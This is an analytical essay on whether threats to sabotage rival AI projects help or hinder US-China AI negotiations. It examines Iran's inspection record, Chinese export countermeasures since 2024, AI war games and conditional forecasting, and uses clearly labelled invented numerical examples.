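| July 2 | A law suspending cooperation with the IAEA takes effect |
| July 4 | The remaining IAEA inspectors leave Iran |
| Late August | Inspectors return to the Bushehr power plant, which nobody had bombed |
| September 9 | Iran and the IAEA agree in Cairo on steps towards resuming inspections |
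| Late September | United Nations sanctions return after Britain, France and Germany trigger them |
| November 20 | The IAEA's board demands information about the bombed sites and the uranium, and Iran ends the Cairo arrangement |

The IAEA could no longer verify the location of about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. By March 2026, Iran was again at war with the United States and Israel. The war had stalled but not ended by September, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026).

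Iran's law suspending cooperation with inspectors took effect ten days after the American bombing and was publicly reported, so it was a much earlier sign than Iraq's secret enrichment plants had been after the Osirak bombing. Disclosure can change quickly because a government can send inspectors away with an order, while a new plant takes years to build.

The restrictions had other causes besides the bombing. Iran had also limited inspections in 2021, under a law that its parliament passed days after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist, which Iran blamed on Israel. The law was partly a bargaining move, because it reduced access only if other countries kept their sanctions in place. In 2025, inspectors' findings at the bombed sites could also have shown the attackers what had survived. A government whose AI training site had been sabotaged would have the same reason to keep inspectors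 out.

Iran is an imperfect guide to how China would respond. Inspectors in Iran lost access that a treaty already required, whereas China and the United States have no AI inspections to lose. Iran was also bombed, while Americans have so far only discussed bombing Chinese data centers. The case fits MAIM's claim that a threat can start negotiations, but it suggests that carrying out the threat can destroy the access needed for a verified agreement. The timing of the first attack also gave other governments a reason to doubt that negotiating would protect them, which makes any assurance offered with a later threat less credible.

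### Which official signs are most informative

Outsiders mostly cannot see the most informative signs from the incident channel, and the signs they can see have ordinary explanations. The table ranks five signs from most to least informative.

| Sign | How to read it | Who can see it | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted warnings | Strong evidence against harm if the warning reveals the sender's own weakness | The two governments, unless one announces it | None known |
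| Response time | A fast, useful answer to a real message is encouraging; silence is a bad sign | The two governments, though a frustrated sender may complain | None known |
| Rank and expertise of delegations | Senior officials and technical experts together suggest serious work | Usually public | Senior economic officials in September |
| Answered tests | Weak evidence alone, but they make later silence easier to interpret | The two governments | None announced |
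| Missed dates | Weak evidence, because schedules slip for many reasons | Public if the governments set a clear date | November round unconfirmed |

An unprompted warning ranks first because a government that reports an escaped model before anyone else has noticed exposes itself to criticism and perhaps to sabotage. A government that felt seriously threatened would be unlikely to take that risk. However, the warning would not show that threats were helping, because two governments that ignored the threats might also warn each other about dangerous accidents.

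How quickly a government should reply depends on the incident. In 2017, Russian military hackers released a destructive program called NotPetya in Ukraine, and it reached companies around the world within hours. A reply three days later would be almost useless against something similar, but it might be reasonable if one government asked the other to explain a worrying result in a safety test.

One way to judge future delegations is whether they include specialists in the subjects Bessent listed. An exchange on testing models before release would need people who do that testing, such as staff from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and its Chinese counterparts. If Bessent and He again lead the talks without such specialists, the dialogue may have political support but will probably make little technical progress.

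Answered tests rank low because duty officers can keep answering them even when their leaders are hostile. The Moscow hotline's operators did so through some of the worst years of the Cold War. Tests are useful mainly because they rule out technical faults. In the earlier invented example, a message had a 5% chance of going unanswered if threats help, 30% if they harm and 15% if they have no effect. If broken equipment and absent staff account for 4 percentage points of each figure, and a successful test that morning rules both out, the chances fall to 1%, 26% and 11%. An unanswered message would then move the estimates to 2% for help, 53% for harm and 45% for no effect, compared with 8%, 46% and 46% without the test. "No effect" remains likely because the message might have gone unanswered over a quarrel about Taiwan, which the test cannot rule out.

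Missed dates are easy to observe but are weak evidence. The September agreement set a deadline for an exchange but not for opening the channel, so outsiders cannot say that the channel is late. If the two governments published an opening date, outsiders could check whether they met it, and missing it would embarrass them somewhat.

Outsiders are more likely to hear about failures than successes. The Pentagon revealed China's refusal of Austin's call three days after the balloon was shot down, because it wanted to show that China was the one refusing to talk. A government whose AI warning went unanswered would have a similar reason to complain publicly, while one that received a helpful warning might keep quiet to protect the sender. No government has publicly complained so far, which is slight evidence that neither has sent an urgent warning and been ignored.

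## Retaliatory export measures

Trade retaliation is easier to follow than private messages because China's commerce ministry publishes its countermeasures with a date and a legal basis. This lets outsiders check how quickly China responded and how its response compares with what provoked it.

### Restrictions and replies since 2024

| American restriction | Chinese reply | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| December 2, 2024: wider controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | December 3: near-ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | 1 day |
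| September 12, 2025: 23 Chinese companies added to the Entity List | September 13: trade investigations into American chips and chip policy | 1 day |
| September 16, 2025: 11 more Chinese entities added | September 25: penalties on six American entities | 9 days |
| September 29, 2025: affiliates rule | October 9: controls on rare earths, battery materials and related technology | 10 days |
| June 8, 2026: Pentagon expands its list of "Chinese military companies" | June 22: restrictions on 56 American entities | 14 days |
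| July 31, 2026: 43 Chinese companies added to a forced-labor list | August 5: drone export controls, penalties on six American entities and other measures | 5 days |
| November 16, 2026: limits on remote access to advanced chips | November 17: warning of countermeasures | 1 day |

The Entity List names foreign organizations that American exporters may not supply without a license. The affiliates rule extended this restriction to any company at least half owned by listed organizations. According to a chronology by Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, the rule raised the number of affected Chinese entities from just over 1,100 to many thousands. China responded with controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and many electronic parts.

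Statements by China's commerce ministry support several of these pairings. In June 2026, the ministry said it was responding to the Pentagon's list (MOFCOM, 2026). In August, it complained that the July 31 listing had come one day after senior trade officials from both countries spoke by video, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026).

The time each response took is less certain than which measure it responded to. The August package was also a response to a series of decisions by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator. *‘No choice but to take necessary countermeasures’* (Wu and Leung, 2026) reports that the FCC banned imports of new Chinese drones in December 2025. If the Chinese drone controls were a response to that ban, they came more than seven months later.

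The rare earth controls have a similar problem. The United States listed another 16 Chinese entities on October 8, 2025, so the lag between the US action and the controls could be one day instead of ten. The controls came in several detailed announcements, one of which applied Chinese law to goods made abroad. Beijing had probably prepared at least some of them before the affiliates rule appeared and was waiting for an occasion to use them.

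The table also makes retaliation look more automatic than it is, because it leaves out restrictions that drew only a protest. When the Pentagon added Tencent and the battery maker CATL to its military list in 2025, Beijing criticized the decision but took no further visible action. After the longer list of June 2026, Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* (2026) put the chance of retaliation at only about 30%, but China did retaliate.

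Beijing has also objected to some chip restrictions without retaliating. On June 4, 2026, the ministry objected to an American move to close "regulatory loopholes" in the chip industry, but Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) reports no threat of countermeasures. The ministry also opposed American sanctions on Chinese AI companies that October, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), and no countermeasure seems to have followed.

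China may tolerate some chip restrictions because they fit its industrial policy. Cui observed that in the summer of 2025 Beijing stopped hoping for looser American controls and focused more on protecting its own chipmakers. That November it told new state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips, according to Chu (2026).

### How the talks fared

The August 2026 countermeasures did not stop the AI talks. The ministry threatened more if Washington introduced new restrictions, but 51 days later the two governments announced their AI dialogue and incident channel. They also extended their trade truce at the same summit, according to Open Magazine's *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026).

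However, causation may also run the other way. Xi was already expected in Washington in September, so Beijing had a reason to keep its penalties small. American officials seem to make similar calculations. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have tried to avoid a "blow up" in relations by delaying restrictions on a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). If both governments hold back before important meetings, small penalties and successful meetings will tend to occur together even if neither causes the other.

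The remote access rule of November 16 was a harder test. Chinese companies had been legally renting Nvidia's best chips in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*, 2026). The rule requires overseas data centers that serve companies from China and several other countries to identify their users, and it requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented overseas data centers would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027.

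The next day, the commerce ministry said China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, but also asked to resolve the dispute through consultation (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). Neither ministry mentioned the AI dialogue in these reported remarks.

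Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days after the warning. They reached no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). On November 24, China extended its suspension of the 2024 restrictions on gallium, germanium and other materials until January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

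The extension is better evidence of restraint than silence would have been. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) points out that the suspension was due to end on November 27, so Beijing could have retaliated by letting it expire. But China had probably planned the extension before the rule's consequences were clear, and it lasts only two months, compared with about a year for the original suspension. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told the newspaper that Beijing was keeping a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next chip measure went further.

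On December 1 the ministry objected to an American advisory about doing business in China, again without announcing a countermeasure (Xinhua, *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China*, 2026). By December 5, 19 days had passed since the remote access rule, longer than any lag in the table. This suggests China has decided to hold back for now, although its slow reply to the FCC's drone ban shows that it could still act.

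The rule might have disrupted the AI exchange that was planned but not confirmed for November. There is no public evidence that it did, and a protest by Beijing would have achieved little unless others noticed it.

### Did rare earths produce the 2025 truce?

Some observers think Chinese retaliation can help negotiations. The Straits Times, for example, describes China's control of critical minerals as powerful leverage that helped make Washington back down in 2025.

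China began requiring licenses for exports of seven rare earths on April 4, 2025, two days after Trump announced steep new tariffs. The two governments agreed to cut tariffs in May, but American officials thought China was slow to resume rare earth shipments. The United States then blocked shipments of ethane and told companies that make chip design software to stop serving Chinese customers. Foreign media reported that these measures were a response to the slow shipments.

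At talks in London that June, China agreed to process qualifying license applications, and the United States agreed to remove a series of restrictions. Cui considers this a turning point because Washington had insisted that its export controls were a matter of national security and not open to negotiation.

The pattern repeated on a larger scale in October. After China announced its new rare earth controls, Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods and suggested he might cancel his meeting with Xi, according to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025). Three weeks after the controls appeared, the two leaders met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a truce. In the main exchange, the United States suspended the affiliates rule and China suspended its October 9 controls, each for a year, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2025).

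Given this sequence, China's rare earth restrictions probably gave Washington a strong reason to settle. They are less likely to have produced the truce by themselves, because the American tariff threat gave Beijing a reason to settle too. The truce also covered tariffs, fentanyl and soybeans. China's gain on export controls was modest, since the rule that Washington suspended was only a month old and the ban on selling China the most advanced AI chips remained.

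The truce is some evidence for the general claim that pressure can lead to negotiation. It also fits the argument that a threat must come with an assurance, since each government could offer to suspend its own measure if the other did the same. Exporters would quickly notice if China stopped issuing licenses, so neither side needed elaborate verification. An agreement not to train certain AI models would be much harder to check.

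The same pressure also gave both countries a reason to depend less on each other. After the October controls, the chairman of the House committee on China called for faster progress towards supply chains outside China's control. China's new penalties in June 2026 covered two American rare earth companies, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. Beijing also used the truce to add to its legal tools. According to Chu, it issued regulations in April 2026 that authorize countermeasures against foreign governments that discriminate against Chinese supply chains or apply their laws abroad.

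Supporters and critics of deterrence could therefore both cite the trade war. The threats led to a deal, but they also led each side to protect itself against future threats, the economic equivalent of hardening. Rare earth leverage should weaken as other countries build their own mines and refineries.

### The draft controls on AI technology

On October 16, 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies to its catalog of exports that it bans or restricts. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

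The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for national defense or critical infrastructure. It could also restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading abilities (Chan, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, 2026). Foreigners could still use restricted models through programming interfaces (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). Although the list is a draft, some transfers have needed advance registration since the day it appeared (EconoTimes, *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access*, 2026).

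There is little evidence that the draft was retaliation. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes it as routine management not directed at any specific country. Beijing might say this even if the United States were the target, but a government punishing a rival usually makes the connection clear. The draft also came three weeks after the AI dialogue was announced and a month before the remote access rule, so it could not have been a reply to that rule.

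Ordinary regulation is a better explanation. China has developed AI that foreign companies want, and its travel controls on AI experts already suggested that it feared losing technology. The ministry cited national security and said it also wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. That last aim resembles what Xi has said in talks with Trump, although export restrictions are an indirect way to pursue it.

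Ordinary regulations can still help in bargaining. In August 2020, China added content-recommendation technology to the same catalog, three weeks after Trump had ordered action against the video app TikTok. This gave Beijing a say in any sale that included TikTok's algorithm, which it later used in negotiations. The 2026 draft could serve a similar purpose, because China can narrow it, delay it or put it into force. An offer to relax particular entries in exchange for access to American chips would be good evidence of bargaining, but Beijing does not seem to have made one publicly.

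Beijing's controls could also complicate negotiated limits, perhaps unintentionally. If the two countries agreed to test each other's most capable models, sending a large Chinese model abroad might require an export license. Testing it through a programming interface might not require one, but inspectors would learn less without examining the model itself.

### Which features are informative

China has retaliated against American restrictions for years, so another countermeasure is weak evidence about the effects of sabotage threats. Some features of a countermeasure are better evidence than the fact that China imposed it.

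An offer to consult is usually weak evidence because it is easy to repeat. The ministry called for consultation in both August and November 2026, once alongside penalties and once alongside a warning. A meeting that takes place is stronger evidence. The two countries' new Board of Trade met for the first time on November 13 and planned a meeting of its agricultural working group, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). If that group meets despite the remote access rule, it will show that Beijing is still willing to do practical work, at least on farming.

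How proportionate a reply is helps show whether a government wants to contain a dispute. China's June 2026 reply covered 56 American entities, but most were defense companies that already sold little to China. Procurement officials could still buy products that American-owned companies made in China. The law firm Arnold & Porter thought the narrow choice of targets might mean that Beijing wanted to avoid a significant escalation (*China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies*, 2026).

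Governments often disagree about what is proportionate. Cui called the October 2025 controls reciprocal because they copied American legal methods, including the 50% ownership rule, while American officials called them an escalation. The controls applied to some foreign products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, so they could affect a very large number of ordinary goods. An observer should therefore compare the amount of trade affected as well as the legal form. A reply much larger than its stated cause suggests that the government is also responding to something else, though this could be accumulated trade disputes. Geopolitechs suspected this even of the limited reply of June 2026.

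Export restrictions leave more room for a deal when they are easy to reverse. China suspended the gallium restrictions without repealing them, so it can restore them quickly or, if relations improve, extend the suspension. But its ban on exporting dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses) to American military users stayed in force throughout the truce, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). A permanent ban on civilian exports would be a worse sign for negotiations than another temporary one.

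Penalties aimed specifically at AI would deserve more attention than general trade penalties. The October 2025 controls included one, a plan to review exports case by case if the buyer would use them for advanced chips or for AI research with potential military applications, but China suspended it along with the rest. The August 2026 measures concerned drones, product testing and office equipment, and none was aimed at AI models. The leading American AI companies do little business in China, so Beijing has few direct ways to punish them through trade. Their absence from the lists of targets is therefore only weak evidence that Beijing wants to protect the AI talks.

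The most informative feature of a retaliatory export measure would be an explicit link to suspending the talks. China suspended arms control talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan, but it does not appear to have suspended talks over any of the disputes in the table that arose after the AI dialogue began.

An invented example shows how much more informative such a link would be, using the same starting estimates as before.

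| | Threats help | Threats harm | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Chance of a countermeasure that cites export controls | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| Estimate after seeing one | 24% | 25% | 51% |
| Chance that China suspends AI talks and cites sabotage threats | 1% | 15% | 1% |
| Estimate after seeing that | 6% | 83% | 11% |

The figures in the last two rows assume that governments rarely give false reasons. If Beijing wanted to leave the talks anyway, an American threat would be a convenient excuse, and the estimate for harm should be lower.

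### From trade penalties to sabotage threats

All the countermeasures in the table were responses to export controls, import bans or listings of companies. None responded to a threat to sabotage AI projects, since the United States does not appear to have officially made one. A government would be unlikely to impose trade penalties because a think tank had discussed military strikes. That no countermeasure mentions sabotage is therefore poor evidence that Chinese leaders are unconcerned about it.

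Their reaction may also show up outside trade policy. Governments use trade countermeasures to press Washington to remove export controls. A government that expected sabotage would have more urgent things to do than restrict gallium exports, such as protecting its data centers or threatening sabotage in return.

The American controls also have a different purpose. When the remote access rule appeared, the chairman of the House committee on China said it would help protect the American lead in the AI race (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). Chinese restraint would not get such a rule lifted, so China's anger about chip controls is weak evidence of how it would respond to a narrower threat that came with a credible assurance.

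The trade record shows that the two governments can penalize each other's companies and still agree to talk about AI, but not that the talks would survive an official threat to attack data centers, let alone an attack. The penalties of 2026 were mild compared with those of 2025, and the leaders wanted to protect several planned meetings.

The record also provides a baseline. In most of these cases, China replied within two weeks with a measure similar to the American one, and in 2026 it did not interfere with the AI talks. If Beijing suspended the AI dialogue after an American threat but kept the trade truce, it would be clearly departing from this pattern. The truce is due to expire on January 10, 2027, so threats made around that date would be especially hard to evaluate.

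## War games and forecasts

No state is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's AI project after threatening to do so. The Iranian drones that hit Amazon's data centers in March 2026 were part of a wider war. People have therefore seen how such threats lead to talks or breakdown mainly in games, where players act as governments and companies. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI alone has run hundreds of simulations about advanced AI. Games have an advantage over history because the organizers can ask both sides afterwards what they thought each move meant.

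*How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a simulation from the 2010s with real Chinese participants. The American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines and expected this to reassure Beijing. The Chinese team was alarmed because it thought the carrier could now attack from a place where it was harder to hit.

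This is a single episode about ships, but something similar could happen with AI. If the United States dispersed its data centers, as Mazarr recommends, Americans might see the move as purely defensive, while Chinese analysts might conclude that Washington was preparing to sabotage Chinese projects and wanted to withstand retaliation.

### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build very powerful AI. Usually two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies. Each turn represents two years. In each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort without knowing what the others have chosen. It can keep these choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. A full game takes four or five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

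*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Working from memory, with written records of only 17 games, three facilitators separately listed the patterns they had noticed, then grouped their answers in a session led by a fourth author. The three had also designed the game and regularly compared notes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent observers.

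In "quite a few" games, the side that had fallen behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. The attacker was usually a government working with a company from its own country. In one example, the Chinese government and Tencent learn that Alphabet is close to success and launch a joint cyberattack to halt the project or steal the technology. Some teams used military force, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. The facilitators think the losing side felt justified because, with no treaty protecting its independence, it saw the leader's success as a threat to its existence.

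These attacks support MAIM's premise that a lagging state will want to sabotage the leader. They are weaker evidence on whether the prospect of sabotage restrains anyone. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report how often the attackers had announced a threat beforehand, and a surprise attack can't deter the project it hits. If a leader slowed down for fear of attack, the facilitators would have no attack to remember, so their list of recurring events could miss successful deterrence.

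Negotiations often began near the end of the game, when one side was about to succeed. They usually failed for lack of time, and hasty agreements often ended in cheating and then conflict. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly. The facilitator then asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one did not. The best outcomes came when players had built trust over several turns and agreed on strong verification.

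The facilitators also came to think that a promise to respect other governments' autonomy after the race was critical. This fits IAPS's concern about how the leader would behave once it had succeeded.

### Did any visible move come first?

Several moves in Intelligence Rising might have served as early signs, but each has a weakness.

- Governments often took over AI companies or formed partnerships with them late in the game. This suggests that the race was nearly over, but not whether it would end in an agreement or an attack.
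- Teams stole AI models or research secrets in almost every game, so theft has a very high base rate. The victims often found out too late to respond.
- Teams built up their military power in public, but could build up their ability to carry out cyberattacks in secret. The facilitators found the military buildup less destabilizing, possibly because everyone could see it. An outside observer would thus have had the best view of the less dangerous buildup.

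The game could have provided better evidence about the order of events. After each game, facilitators were supposed to fill in a form describing what happened in its early, middle, late and final stages, and how prominent certain themes had been, including agreements, military threats and espionage. A researcher could use the completed forms to check whether public threats tended to precede agreements or attacks. The published lessons describe common patterns but do not include how often each sequence occurred.

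With only 17 records, one or two games could substantially change the result of even a careful count. Suppose, in an invented example, that eight games ended in breakdown and nine in agreement. A public threat came first in six of the breakdowns and three of the agreements, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.25 in favor of breakdown. If one game in each group had differed in whether a threat came first, the ratio could have been as low as 1.4 or as high as 3.9.

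RAND's published exercises examine an earlier step, the advice a government receives. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the United States had, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who believed AGI would give an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

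A government skipping its normal reviews may be a sign to watch for, since the officials it leaves out may complain and journalists may hear of it. But a government might also hurry to offer a deal before its rival's project finishes, so haste would indicate urgency more than hostility.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a different scenario, Robot Insurgency. Players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of senior officials who advise the American president. Exercises in which players advise Washington can show which beliefs make American advisers more aggressive, but they are poorly suited to showing whether China would then negotiate, hide its projects or strike back. Root's mathematical model includes China's response, but derives it from assumed payoffs.

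### Who plays, and by what rules

Of the 43 Intelligence Rising games, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States and eight entirely online. The rest were in Belgium, Sweden, France and Singapore, and none was in China. Players were mostly American or European, and many felt more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. The facilitators observed that teams playing China tended to behave consistently and to take safety at least as seriously as teams playing the United States. This may reflect how Western players imagine China more than how Beijing would act.

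The players were also unusually interested in AI. At least 39 games included people working in or training for AI development or governance, and five took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common. Such players may be quicker than real officials to believe that a rival is about to build a decisive technology. In RAND's exercises, that belief was associated with more aggressive advice.

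Some results partly follow from the games' rules. Intelligence Rising gives teams conditions for winning and lets them act in secret, which encourages deception. The facilitator also makes cheating easier or harder depending on how much effort the players put into verification, so the game's results aren't independent evidence that verification prevents cheating.

When teams know a war game is about to end, they no longer have to fear later punishment, which is what supports restraint in Abraham and colleagues' repeated game. Real governments would still have to deal with each other after an attack, unless they believed that superintelligence would end the competition for good. The late attacks may therefore be realistic if MAIM's proponents are right about a sudden, decisive advantage, but they may be mostly a product of the rules if Mazarr is right about gradual progress.

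Using AI models as players would make it easy to run a war game thousands of times. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a game in which two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute. Escalation in such games could come from the model, its instructions or the scenario, and it is hard to know which. Panda and Reddie (2026) observe in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* that experiments of this kind have produced alarming headlines.

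A thousand games between copies of one AI model are not independent observations. If the model misrepresents how Chinese leaders think, it will do so in every game, and the results will look precise but be inaccurate. AI players are more useful for testing whether a small change in the rules reverses the result. If it does, a few games between humans under one version of the rules are weak evidence.

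As far as the public record shows, nobody has run a war game designed to test early signs. Such a game would randomly assign some groups a sabotage threat with an assurance, some a threat without one, and some no threat. Chinese participants would play China. Halfway through, observers who had seen only the public moves would predict how each game would end, to test whether the signs help people who don't know the teams' secrets.

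### Conditional forecasts

Experts can use conditional forecasting to judge how informative a sign would be before it appears. They estimate the chance of an outcome if the sign appears and the chance if it does not. The larger the difference, the more informative they think the sign is.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, arranges such questions into conditional trees, in which each branch is an event that may or may not happen. For its 2024 report *Conditional Trees*, FRI interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, generalists with excellent forecasting records, and produced 75 questions about events that would change the interviewees' minds about AI risk. Eight superforecasters then estimated how the answers would affect their forecasts of whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Questions that would be settled by 2030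 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites.

This shows that interviews can find questions that forecasters consider important, but it will be decades before anyone can check whether the forecasters are right about what the answers would mean. Forecasts of a US-China agreement within two years would be much easier to score.

In an invented example of the method, a forecaster gives negotiated limits a 12% chance of being agreed within two years and considers two signs that might appear in the first year.

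| | Joint inspection of a data center | Public test of the incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the sign appears | 5% | 50% |
| Chance of limits if it appears | 60% | 18% |
| Chance of limits if it does not | 9.5% | 6% |
| Difference | 50.5 points | 12 points |
| Average change in the forecast | 4.8 points | 6 points |

A joint inspection would be much stronger evidence than the test. By Bayes' rule, these figures imply that an inspection is 11 times as likely if limits are coming as if they are not, compared with only 1.6 times for the test. But the inspection will probably not happen, and its absence would lower the forecast by only 2.5 points, while the forecast would move by 6 points whether or not the test took place. A government with few analysts might therefore learn more on average by following the test, although it should still pay attention if somebody announced an inspection.

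Conditional forecasts can mislead when the condition is a threat. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that relations are equally likely to be good or bad. Limits have a 20% chance if relations are good and a 4% chance if they are bad, whether or not there is a threat. But governments make threats 10% of the time when relations are good and 50% of the time when they are bad. An accurate forecaster would then give limits a 7% chance with a threat and a 14% chance without one. Threats would appear to halve the chance of limits even though they had no effect. Organizers can reduce this problem by asking for separate forecasts under good and bad relations.

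Better questions may also do little to bring supporters and critics of deterrence together. In another FRI study from 2024, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a worried group gave AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, while a skeptical group gave it 0.12%. The groups searched together for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds. The answer to one of the best questions would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. Supporters and critics of deterrence might likewise agree on what a sign means and still disagree about sabotage threats after seeing it.

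No public forecast seems to compare the chance of a US-China agreement on AI with and without sabotage threats. A forecast of an "AI agreement" would be hard to use because the term could cover anything from a hotline to a halt in development. After the Shenzhen meeting in November, forecasters could have argued over whether Bessent's account of a promise about military decisions counted. A better question would count an agreement only if both governments published the same text, and if that text limited some kind of AI development and specified how each side could check compliance.

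Forecasters could then estimate the chance of such a text under three conditions: no official threat, a threat alone, and a threat with a specific assurance. If supporters and critics gave similar estimates for a threat alone but different ones for a threat with an assurance, that would show they mainly disagreed about whether a rival would believe the assurance.
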